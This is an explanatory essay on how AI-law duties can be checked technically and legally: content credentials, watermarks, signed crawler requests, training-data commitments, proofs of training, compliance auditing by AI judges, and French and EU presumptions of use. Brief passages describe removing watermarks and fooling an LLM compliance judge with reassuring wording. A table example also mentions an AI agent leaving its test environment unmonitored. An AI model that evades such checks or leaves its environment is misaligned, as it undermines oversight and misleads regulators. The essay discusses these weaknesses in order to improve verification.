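The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a related voluntary code of practice by the end of that month. One signatory, OpenAI, combines signed metadata with a watermark (高).

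### Signed metadata

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its records, known as Content Credentials, travel inside the image file. In shortened form, a record for an AI-generated image contains entries like these, with an invented company and fingerprint:

```
action:               c2pa.created
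digitalSourceType:    trainedAlgorithmicMedia
image hash:           9f3c...
signed by:            Example AI Ltd
```

The second entry means a trained model produced the image. The hash is a digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. The provider signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

Software checks such a record in three steps. It recalculates the image's hash and compares it with the one in the record, verifies the signature, and checks whether a trusted organisation has confirmed that the key belongs to Example AI. If all three checks succeed, the company signed this exact image. Someone who edits the image cannot make the record match the edited version without the company's key.

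But anyone can remove the record without the key. Taking a screenshot of the image or uploading it can strip the record as easily as it can strip a photographer's opt-out, and the image then looks like any other file without credentials.

A valid signature also identifies who signed a record without proving that the record is true. In 2025, a photographer discovered that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. A false record from an AI provider would be easier to expose, because a regulator can generate an image with the provider's system and check whether the record describes it correctly.

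### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google DeepMind's SynthID uses one program to change an image's pixels in ways people do not notice. A second program, trained together with the first, looks for the resulting pattern and estimates how likely it is that an image contains the watermark. People can upload an image to Google's Gemini chatbot and ask whether it has a SynthID watermark.

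For text, the watermark can be an excess of "green" words, as described earlier. Suppose half of all words would be green by chance. For a text of n words, of which g are green, the detector can calculate

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4),

which measures how far the count lies above the expected number. With 130 green words out of 200, z is about 4.2, and an unmarked text would reach this by chance only about once in 70,000 cases. With 13 green words out of 20, the share is the same but z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked texts would do as well. A watermark can therefore identify a long essay but not a short comment.

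Watermarks survive ordinary changes such as compression, resizing and moderate cropping, but are less secure against deliberate removal. A second AI model can redraw an image so that it looks the same but has different pixels, and paraphrasing a text replaces many of the words that carry the watermark. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented a tool that removes many image watermarks without knowing which method produced them.

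If only the provider can check for its watermark, journalists and regulators have to rely on the provider's answer. But unlimited public access to the detector would let a forger keep changing an image until the detector no longer finds the mark. A limited number of free checks for the public seems a reasonable compromise, and regulators could have unlimited access.

Combining the two methods helps because the watermark may survive when a website deletes the metadata. A positive result may still come from a real photograph that was edited with AI. Google's photo editor adds SynthID to some photographs edited this way, so the mark may mean that software replaced the sky above a real street.

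### How many generators and platforms use the marks

Researchers at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators in a study published in 2025. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and 18% had visible labels for deepfakes. The study took place well before Article 50 applied, so these figures do not show that anyone broke the law. A regulator could now use them as a baseline, repeat the study, and treat every missing mark as a possible violation.

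The platforms where people see the images were not much better. In a 2025 audit, the publication *Indicator* posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. That October, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real.

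Article 50 puts the duty to mark content on the provider of the generator, not on the social network that later deletes the metadata. California also covers platforms. Under AB 853, a 2025 law, large platforms are due to show users the provenance data they find from January 2027, and may not knowingly remove it. A regulator can easily test this by uploading an image with valid credentials, downloading it again and comparing the two files.

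### Testing a generator and judging a found image

A regulator can check a provider's compliance with Article 50 much as CalPrivacy checks a website. The regulator opens an account, generates 200 images with different prompts and looks for the marks. If all 200 are marked, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of images made in the same way lack a mark. If some marks are missing, it knows which company made the images, when, and with which settings. It should repeat the test through every route that customers use, because a provider might mark images in its app but not those it delivers to other companies' software.

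An unmarked image on social media provides almost none of this information. It may be a photograph, or it may come from a compliant generator whose mark somebody removed or from a model that anyone can download and run. Such models often ship with watermarking code that users can switch off.

Suppose 30% of the images on a platform come from AI and 60% of those still carry a readable mark. Out of 1,000 images, 300 are AI-generated and 180 of them have a mark. Of the 820 unmarked images, 120 come from AI, or about 15%. A missing mark therefore lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 30% to about 15%, which is some evidence that it is a real photograph but does not prove it. If people learn to trust unmarked images, forgers have more reason to remove the marks.

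Outsiders can test whether a provider complies with Article 50 by generating images with its model and checking them for marks, but this does not protect a voter from a deepfake made with an unmarked model. The voter would benefit more from evidence that a real picture is authentic, such as a news agency's signed credentials. These credentials help only if the platform preserves them.

A simple test also does not guarantee enforcement. In the EU, the AI Office shares responsibility with national authorities, and by March 2026 only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission. A journalist could test 50 generators in a week but, in some countries, might not know where to send the results.

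### What happens after the test

Outsiders can test both GPC and the marks on AI output because the tester starts the process, receives the result directly and knows which company produced it. The law also defines the correct result precisely enough for software to recognise it, at least in most cases. An opt-out from AI training is also a signal, but the publisher cannot see how the developer responds to it.

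Even a perfect test result covers only what the company sends back to the tester. Suppose a shop responds to the GPC signal by removing all advertising code from its pages. Its server still has a record of what the visitor looked at and could later send it directly to an advertising company. This transfer would not pass through the visitor's browser, so it would not appear in a recording of the browser's traffic. Such server-to-server connections are common, and they forward the opt-out only if someone has configured them to.

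Disney's opt-out form stopped the use of data on Disney's own advertising platform, but the company continued to share data with outside advertising companies, according to Mondaq's *California Attorney General Settles CCPA Enforcement Action Against Disney*. A customer who filled in the form had little chance of noticing that the sharing continued.

Stricter tests of websites could encourage companies to move tracking to their servers, where it is harder to see. Cryptographic proof of internal processes might eventually help, but for now regulators need access to records. CalPrivacy set up an Audits Division in February 2026 and announced its first audit of an entire sector in July. The audit covers gig economy platforms and will end with a public report, according to Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026).

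## Technical proof of what a developer did

Most duties in AI law are harder for outsiders to test than a website's response to a privacy signal. A duty that meets the five conditions in this table is machine-checkable, meaning software can test whether a company fulfilled it.

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule reduces to a yes-or-no test | a platform may not remove an image's provenance data | a training-data summary must be "sufficiently detailed" |
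| The act leaves a record | a crawler downloads a page, and the server logs it | an AI agent leaves its test environment while nothing is monitoring it |
| The record identifies the actor | a tester generates an image with a known company's model | spam arrives with a false sender address |
| The record is complete | a data broker missing from the public registry has not registered | a server log omits copies that a developer took from other sites |
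| Someone independent can read the record | anyone can open a website and record the traffic | only the employer can see how its recruiters used a hiring tool |

The news publisher's opt-out passes only part of this test. Whether a developer copied a page after the publisher opted out is a yes-or-no question, at least if the opt-out is a line in robots.txt. A direct download also leaves an entry in the publisher's server log. But the crawler can use a false name, the log doesn't record indirect copies, and the training data are on the developer's own machines. Engineers are working on all three problems, with very uneven success.

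### Signed crawler requests

Any program can call itself GPTBot. Network addresses are better evidence, but crawlers often run on rented cloud machines whose addresses many customers share. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) propose that crawlers sign their requests. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted their draft as its first document in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, but the draft is not yet a finished standard.

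As with Content Credentials, the operator signs with a secret key and publishes the matching public key. The crawler adds three headers to each request. In shortened form, with an invented operator, a signed request looks like this:

```
GET /news/budget.html
Signature-Agent: sig="https://crawler.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
                 created=1791968400; expires=1791972000
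Signature: sig=k7Qx...
```

`Signature-Agent` points the publisher's server to the public key. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and sets how long the signature is valid, here one hour. If the signature matches the published key, the publisher can attribute the request to whoever controls crawler.example.

A publisher that collects evidence should check which parts of the request the signature covers. "@authority" stands for the website's name and "@path" for the page. The draft lets operators leave out the page, and a signature that covers only the name is valid for any page on the site until it expires. The operator could then argue that the publisher moved the signature from one article to another. The publisher also has to save a copy of the public key, because operators replace their keys and delete the old ones.

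Signing is voluntary, and an operator that wants to ignore robots.txt can leave its requests unsigned or set up a new address with a new key. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show who runs the program or whether it is benign, and that an unsigned request is not evidence of evasion. A site can refuse unsigned requests, but this would also lock out its readers, whose browsers do not sign.

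The protocol therefore mainly protects honest operators from impostors. It becomes more useful to publishers as more large operators sign their traffic, because an unsigned visitor claiming to be one of them is then probably lying. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agents' traffic, that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify these signatures, and that the practice is still niche on the open web.

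### Public logs and how browsers forced their adoption

A signature identifies the sender of a request, but it does not make anyone keep honest records. Browser makers solved a similar problem for website certificates. A certificate is a file that a browser uses to check that it has reached the real example.com. Companies known as certificate authorities issue these files. If one issued a certificate for example.com to a criminal, the site's owner would normally not find out.

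Under a system called Certificate Transparency, the certificates that certificate authorities issue go into public logs. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* explains that site owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered, and that anyone else can check whether an authority follows its own rules. In September 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

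The logs are append-only, meaning that their operators can add entries but cannot alter or delete one without leaving a trace. Each operator regularly publishes a signed fingerprint of the log's entire contents, and anyone who kept an older fingerprint can verify that the newer version still contains all the earlier entries.

Certificate authorities are reluctant to publish their mistakes, so Google used its browser, Chrome, to make them log their certificates, one group at a time. From January 2015, Chrome gave "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority checks the owner's legal identity, their special status only if they were in a log (ma.ttias.be's *Certificate Transparency logging now mandatory*). New Symantec certificates had to be logged from June 2016, according to Google's *certificate transparency* documentation. Google then extended the rule to every public certificate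 issued after 30 April 2018. Visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate would see a full-page warning, which few websites could accept because about 60% of internet users used Chrome (The SSL Store's *Certificate Transparency* (2018)).

A certificate authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but Chrome will reject it, so the log covers every certificate that Chrome accepts. There is no equivalent check for training data, since a model works just as well if its developer left a million pages out of the log. A cloud company or a regulator could in principle refuse models without a log entry, but the entry would prove only that the developer had logged something. A browser can compare the certificate it receives with the log's signed receipt, but a finished model contains no list of its training pages to compare with the log.

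### Committing to a dataset without publishing it

A developer that wants to keep its data secret can still fix them on a given date by publishing a short fingerprint. The usual method is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For four web addresses A, B, C and D, it looks like this:

```
                root = hash(P + Q)
               /                  \
       P = hash(a + b)       Q = hash(c + d)
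        /         \           /         \
  a = hash(A)  b = hash(B)  c = hash(C)  d = hash(D)
```

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that C is in the tree, it hands over d and P. The checker computes c from the address, combines it with d to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the published root. The developer cannot swap an address afterwards, because any change would produce a different root.

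Each additional level doubles the number of addresses the tree can hold, so 20 levels can hold 2^20, or just over a million. Proving that one of a million addresses is in the tree takes about 20 hashes, one per level. A common hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof is 640 bytes. For ten billion addresses, it would take 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) suggests such trees for training data, and *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) adds that the developer can put the root in an append-only log, so that it cannot quietly replace the root later.

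Web addresses are easy to guess, so somebody who received d as part of a proof could hash likely addresses until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each address before hashing it.

Proving that an address is absent is harder, because in an unsorted tree the developer would have to reveal all million entries. If the tree is alphabetical, two neighbouring entries are enough. For example, if news.example/bridge and news.example/bus are neighbours, news.example/budget cannot be in the tree, because it would have to be between them. This proof takes at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. But a dishonest developer could hide the address in the wrong place, so somebody first has to check that the whole tree is in order. Some designs avoid this check by using the hash of an address to determine its position.

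Even an accurate proof that the publisher's address is absent from the tree may mislead the publisher. If the developer took the article from a blog, the tree contains the blog's address instead. Hashing the text rather than the address helps little, because developers clean and cut their texts before training, and deleting a single comma changes the hash completely.

A proof of presence or absence also does not show that the developer trained on the committed data. The developer could commit to a clean list and train on a different one. A commitment still has some value, because the developer can no longer change the list when a lawsuit begins. If a whistleblower later produces the real list, the published root proves that the developer's earlier statement was false.

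### Tying the data to the model

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could train first on data it had scraped privately and then on the data it declares, leaving a gap between commitment and use. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a protocol that closes this gap by letting a developer convince a checker which data produced a particular set of weights.

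In their version, the developer gives the checker its training data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The checker could repeat the entire training, but a government that did this for everyone would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore combine three cheaper methods:

- The checker repeats a few segments of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
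- The checker tests the model's short-term memory. A model is briefly better at predicting texts it has just been trained on, so each checkpoint should fit the texts from the segment before it unusually well.
- The developer derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of the data changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same model.

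The new tests use 1.3% as much computing power as the training, because the checker needs to look at only 1% of the texts. Repeating segments takes additional computing power. Choi and colleagues tried the methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on published models with up to one billion. They could detect a transcript combined from two training runs, and one in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

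Undeclared data were harder to detect. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one of 18 segments, the memory test missed it, because a checker cannot test for unknown texts. However, the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating it exposed the addition. Neither method detects smaller additions, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol "cannot yet detect copyright violations". An archive of 50,000 articles with 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.0005% of a training run with ten trillion tokens, so the protocol would probably miss the publisher's case.

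Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Their software stores a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, together with a hash of the data, in a signed append-only record. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check whether the declared data produce the recorded change. They tested this on models with 100 million to two billion weights. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory, which a large developer could accept.

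The record can show whether a particular text was in the training data. But to guard against a false claim that the developer left that text out, a checker needs the training data as well as the finished model. With the model alone, the checker is protected only against undeclared data in general.

The software that signs the record runs on the developer's own machines and is deliberately obscured so that the developer cannot forge its signatures. Liu and Sharma call this protection an engineering assumption. It seems adequate for their purpose, a public leaderboard where researchers certify their own training runs, but a company facing a €300 million fine could hire many people to reverse-engineer the software. *OVIG* (2026) instead has the developer commit to the model, the data and the training rule in advance. A committee then repeats some of the training steps, so it has to see the data.

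### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer keep its data and weights secret. It convinces a checker that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the inputs. Applied to training, it could prove that a model came from a committed dataset and nothing else, but the cost is enormous. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare their own system with earlier ones:

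| System | What the developer proves | Weights in the model | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | training with a privacy guarantee | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | one training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | one training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | one test result of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | one test result of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

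Choi's GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Proving that many at Kaizen's speed would take about six months, even for Kaizen's model, which is a twelfth the size of GPT-2. Newer methods are much faster. Liu and Sharma mention a 2025 system that needs less than a second per step for ten million weights, but they still consider such proofs usually too slow. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a single step for a model with a trillion weights could take up to 28 hours on the same hardware.

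Proofs are already practical for some fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with additional data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that the developer used a dataset it had committed to, provided that it trains only a small set of extra weights. Creating the proof takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step, so 10,000 steps take about two days or more, but a laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. The proof does not cover the data used to train the original model, which is what most publishers want to know about.

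zkLLMPoT is fast because it does not prove how the developer trained the model. The auditor first decides what to measure, and the developer commits to its weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer finally proves the model's score on these texts, and the auditor checks the proof in less than half a second. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, for texts of 512 tokens, and added up the times, so a complete system may be somewhat slower.

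This could help a publisher that hid a random string in a page but cannot see the model's probabilities. The publisher could send the developer all 1,000 candidate strings, and the developer would prove the model's score for each. At 131 seconds per proof, this would take about 36 hours for a model with 13 billion weights, which is reasonable for a lawsuit, although the leading models are much larger. The developer would also have to prove that it had committed to the model its customers use, not to a cleaner one.

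### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into. The processor can sign an attestation, a statement that a particular program ran there on particular inputs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses attestations to certify that a committed model produced a given output from committed inputs. Signing in hardware adds the most overhead, so the system collects many results in a hash tree and has the hardware sign only the root.

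A developer could also train a model inside such an area. The attestation would then list the root of the dataset, the training program and a hash of the finished weights. This would link the weights to the dataset, which a commitment alone does not do. It should also take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor performs the normal computation and signs the result.

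The checker has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the security of the building where the processor is kept. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer under investigation has in its own data centre. With an extracted key, the developer could sign an attestation for a training run that never happened. Inspectors could seal or guard the machines, but the proof would then depend on the people securing them.

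### How many records an auditor has to check

If an auditor can read the records, a random sample is often enough. When a share p of the records is in breach, the probability that n random checks find at least one breach is

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of records are in breach, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one breach. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks are as informative for ten billion web pages as for a million. For rarer breaches, the auditor needs about 3/p checks to have the same chance, where p is the share of records in breach. That is 3,000 checks if one record in a thousand is in breach.

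Suppose a developer has committed to a list of every page it downloaded, with the date of each download. The auditor draws 300 entries, looks up each site's archived robots.txt from the download date and checks whether it excluded the developer's crawler. The auditor has to choose the entries after the commitment, since a developer that knew them beforehand could remove violations from just those 300.

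If all 300 sampled downloads were allowed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all downloads broke a reservation. On a list of ten billion pages, there could still be almost 100 million violations. A sample is therefore better evidence of a developer's general conduct than of how it treated one publisher. To find a page from an archive of 50,000 articles among ten billion, the auditor would need about 600,000 random checks, whereas the publisher could ask whether its own addresses are on the list.

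The same formula applies to the repeated steps in Liu and Sharma's method. If the software repeats 1% of all steps, a developer that falsified 300 steps has a 95% chance of getting caught, while one that falsified five has a 5% chance.

### Using AI to judge vague rules

Sampling works only if the auditor can recognize a breach. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how far experts agree on this in *AIReg-Bench*. They used a language model to write 120 descriptions of fictional high-risk AI systems and had three legal experts rate each for compliance with an article of the AI Act, from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). The experts' agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One credit-scoring system received a 1 from one expert and a 5 from the other two.

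A regulator can replace part of a vague rule with an exact one. The European template for training-data summaries, for example, turns "sufficiently detailed" into fields, and software can check whether the field for domains is empty. Judging whether the text in another field is clear enough still takes a reader, but that reader could be an AI model. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and autonomously. The savings could be large, since Marino and colleagues cite an estimate that assessing a single high-risk system can cost €7,500. Authorities could benefit too. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data and that many agencies lack the resources to act on this.

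The best of the ten models in Marino's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert on all but seven of the 120 documents. OpenAI's o3 mini was far too lenient, scoring higher than the median expert in 54% of cases and lower in only 2%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. But the models were given only the kind of documents companies write about themselves, so a convincing lie would have passed.

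Companies can also learn which phrases get past an automated checker. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) had an open model with 120 billion weights judge advertisements for crypto investments under two British rules. Under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "deliver good outcomes" for customers, the model judged 74% of the ordinary advertisements correctly. When Sarkar added reassuring statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to advertisements that broke this rule, its accuracy fell to 27%. Its accuracy stayed at 92% under the other rule, which requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading. Only 28 of the texts were manipulated in this way, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the method needs no technical skill, and a company could test its wording on the same model before submitting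 it.

A correct verdict does not show that the model applied the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Deleting the rule from the prompt changed only about 5% of verdicts, and replacing it with a rule from an unrelated area changed about 8%. The researchers caution that many of the cases were easy enough to decide without the rule, and the four general-purpose models were right about 90% of the time. The models were also small or old by late 2026. Still, a checker that relies on a general sense of what is allowed could easily miss an amendment, such as one that shortens a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

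AI auditors' explanations are not a reliable safeguard either. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that AI auditors can repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. The paper recommends using ordinary code for every objective question, such as whether a text mentions a certain project, and using AI only for questions that code cannot decide.

*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) goes further and has a language model translate the regulation itself into code. This seems the most promising use, because lawyers can read and correct the code before anyone relies on it. California's usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would become something like this:

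```
late = (time_reported - time_aware) > 15 days
```

The result is the same every time, and no flattering phrase can change it. But the company supplies the value of `time_aware`.

The tools that companies can already use are less advanced. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 public websites and programs for checking compliance with the AI Act, one of them from the Commission. Most were questionnaires, and only two used AI. The researchers entered six invented cases into eight of the questionnaires and analysed the 48 reports they produced. Many reports left out important duties, for example on data governance and cybersecurity, or gave advice too vague to act on. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance", which is a danger for small companies without a lawyer to read the report.

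### Records outside the log

A developer can pass every check described so far and still use reserved articles indirectly. Suppose it trains one model on the articles, has that model write millions of new texts, and trains a second model only on those texts. It could commit to the second dataset and truthfully prove that it trained the second model on that dataset, and none of the publisher's addresses would be in the tree. To close this gap, the developer would have to provide the same proof for every model that generated training data, including models it never released.

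Similarly, an append-only incident log stops a developer from deleting an embarrassing entry, but not from switching off the monitoring before a risky test.

A second record that the developer does not control can reveal some of these omissions, as police reports do for car crashes. Signed requests could provide such a record for crawling. If a publisher has a signed request for news.example/budget, but the developer's committed list of downloads does not contain that page, the list is incomplete, and the developer has signed both the request and the list. Publishers could automate this comparison for every page they serve. It would not catch a developer that bought the pages from somebody else or crawled without signing.

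## Legal choices when violations cannot yet be detected

Proofs of training are still too slow or too easy to evade for the largest models. In the meantime, legislators can pass a law anyway, wait for technical standards, make the developer disprove an accusation, send inspectors into the company, or require consent or payment.

These choices would affect the photographer from the earlier example differently. Suppose she lives in Lyon and has excluded AI crawlers from her website since January 2025. A travel blog has copied some of her pictures, and its robots.txt allows all crawlers. In 2026, a new image generator produces a harbour scene with the same crooked lamp post as one of her photographs. She suspects that the developer trained on her work, but she cannot prove it, and she does not know whether any copy it used came from her site or from the blog.

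### Passing the law first

The photographer can object only because the EU created the opt-out in 2019, before there was a common format for expressing it. TDMRep and Content Signals came later. California's privacy law is an even better example of a right that led to a tool, because engineers designed GPC two years after the state created the right it lets people exercise. Do Not Track began as a signal, and no legal duty to obey it was created afterward.

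An early law can also produce the evidence for a better one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains California's SB 53 this way. Legislators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too soon or leave people unprotected if they wait. California therefore lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices, so that officials can check the disclosures and learn from them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

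A law that nobody can enforce puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A developer that removes every picture whose owner has opted out has less data and higher costs than a rival that ignores the rule. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset for training image models. Many of these notices may not be valid opt-outs under EU law, but their presence in the dataset suggests that the people who collect such data give little thought to what owners want. The FTC refused to create a do-not-email registry partly because it expected spammers to ignore it while honest senders complied.

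One reason to pass a law before violations can be detected is that detection may improve, and authorities can punish old conduct only if a rule was already in force at the time. The evidence also has to survive until detection is possible. If developers had to keep a list of their training images, a photographer who opted out in 2025 could still win a case in 2029. Without that duty, the list may be gone by the time anyone can test it. Passing the law early therefore makes most sense if it also requires developers to keep records, which is a much easier duty to write than one to invent a detection method.

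### Waiting for standards

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, because the European standards bodies did not finish the technical standards in time. The starting date for most of these rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The delay has a practical justification. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and vendors need to know which test will show that their systems comply. If the duty applies before the standard exists, each vendor pays to meet its own interpretation and may have to pay again if the standard differs. An authority would also find it hard to fine a company for guessing wrong.

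Wham makes a similar case for opt-outs on the blog of CCIA, whose member companies would have to follow them. The Commission has examined seven formats, and Wham considers only robots.txt mature enough. Another of the seven attaches the opt-out to a picture's Content Credentials, but their signature shows which camera or program signed the file, not who owns the copyright. The travel blog could therefore sign the photographer's picture and grant permission for it.

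The Commission had hoped to settle the matter in two workshops, but participants disagreed so widely at the first, in June 2026, that the Commission delayed the second. Wham also complains that the Commission did not invite technology trade associations, which presumably include CCIA.

Delays in agreeing on a standard favor AI developers, who can continue training in the meantime and lose little if the committee never agrees. The IETF working group that Wham wants the EU to rely on is already more than a year late. The delay may affect the photographer permanently, because a standard adopted in 2028 will not remove her pictures from a model trained in 2026.

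A deadline can reduce this problem. The high-risk rules now have fixed starting dates, so nobody can postpone them further by failing to finish a standard. The Commission could do the same for opt-outs by announcing that robots.txt and one format for images will count as valid opt-outs from a set date unless the standards bodies agree on something better. Developers who dislike the fallback would then have a reason to negotiate. Even so, waiting is easier to justify for a test that a vendor can repeat later than for training, which is very hard to undo.

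### Presuming that the developer used the work

Normally, the photographer has to prove that the developer used her picture. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume that the developer used it unless the developer showed otherwise.

In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose such a presumption. Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it does not bind the Commission. The presumption would apply whenever a provider had not fully met its transparency duties. Those duties would go well beyond the current summaries of training data and include an itemised list of every protected work. A provider that lost a case would also have to pay the rightholder's reasonable legal costs.

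This trigger is easy to check but very broad. On a literal reading, a provider that left one photograph off a list of billions could be presumed to have used any protected work.

Under a French bill, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a civil court would presume that an AI system had used cultural content if some indication made this plausible. The indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The rule would also apply to lawsuits already under way.

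The Conseil d'État, which advises the French legislature, found that the bill raised no constitutional obstacle and did not conflict with EU law. According to its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), the indication could be a generated picture, an expert's report, a scientific article or a document that emerged in a foreign lawsuit, and one such item could be enough. The developer could answer with its own evidence or ask for a court-appointed expert, who would protect its trade secrets.

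The French presumption would cover only use, not infringement. If the photographer sued, the crooked lamp post might persuade the court to presume that the developer had used her picture. The court would still have to decide whether the mining exception applied and whether she had reserved her rights properly. If the developer showed that it had taken the picture from the blog, which had no opt-out, she could lose.

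### Why a developer would keep records

A presumption could also change what developers do before anyone sues them. Suppose 1,000 photographers who opted out sue a developer, each with enough evidence to trigger the presumption. The developer in fact used the pictures of 300 of them, and each case it loses costs €2,000. Assume that the photographers can prove nothing without the developer's records and that a court can order it to hand over any records it has. The developer would then pay these amounts:

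| Rule | Without records | With complete records |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer must prove use | €0 | €600,000 |
| The court presumes use | €2 million | €600,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, records can only harm the developer, so it has a reason not to keep them. Under the presumption, they save it €1.4 million because they defeat the 700 unfounded claims. In general,

value of records = number of claims × share that are unfounded × cost of losing one claim.

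The effect is weaker for a developer that used almost everything. If it had used the pictures of 950 photographers, records would save it only €100,000, which might not cover the cost of keeping them. But it would lose nearly every case either way. A presumption therefore gives careful developers a reason to document their data, and it still makes careless developers pay.

### Is it possible to prove that a picture was not used?

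In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues that the French bill demands an impossible proof, because a developer cannot show that a particular work is absent from a model's billions of parameters. He adds that works from the same genre or period nearly always resemble each other, so he expects "copyright trolling", in which people sue mainly to obtain settlements.

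The first objection seems weak for photographs. The developer would search its training data, not the model's parameters, for the picture. It could keep a fingerprint of every image, and at eight bytes each, 5.85 billion fingerprints would take up about 47 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The search would also find the copy on the travel blog. A published hash could show that the list of fingerprints was unchanged, but the court would still need a reason to believe that the list was complete.

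Maurel (2026), the member of the National Assembly who reported on the bill, argues more generally in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* that a company that chooses its data is responsible for tracing them, as in other industries. He expects developers to document their sources and sign licences before anyone sues. He notes that licences are still almost non-existent outside the press.

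Rudoni also asks why France needs a presumption if a court-appointed expert can find out what happened. The photographer could ask for an expert under existing rules, but the expert can only examine what the developer has kept. If the developer has kept nothing, the presumption determines who loses.

His worry about resemblance is more convincing. Maurel suggests that even a picture in an artist's style could trigger the presumption. A generated harbour at sunset resembles thousands of photographs, so it is little evidence that the developer used any particular one. A crooked lamp post in exactly the same place as in the photograph is much better evidence. Maurel answers the fear of mass litigation by arguing that lawsuits are expensive for artists, which is true of a single photographer but less true of a company that files hundreds of similar claims. Courts could prevent much of this litigation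 by requiring a resemblance that is hard to explain by chance.

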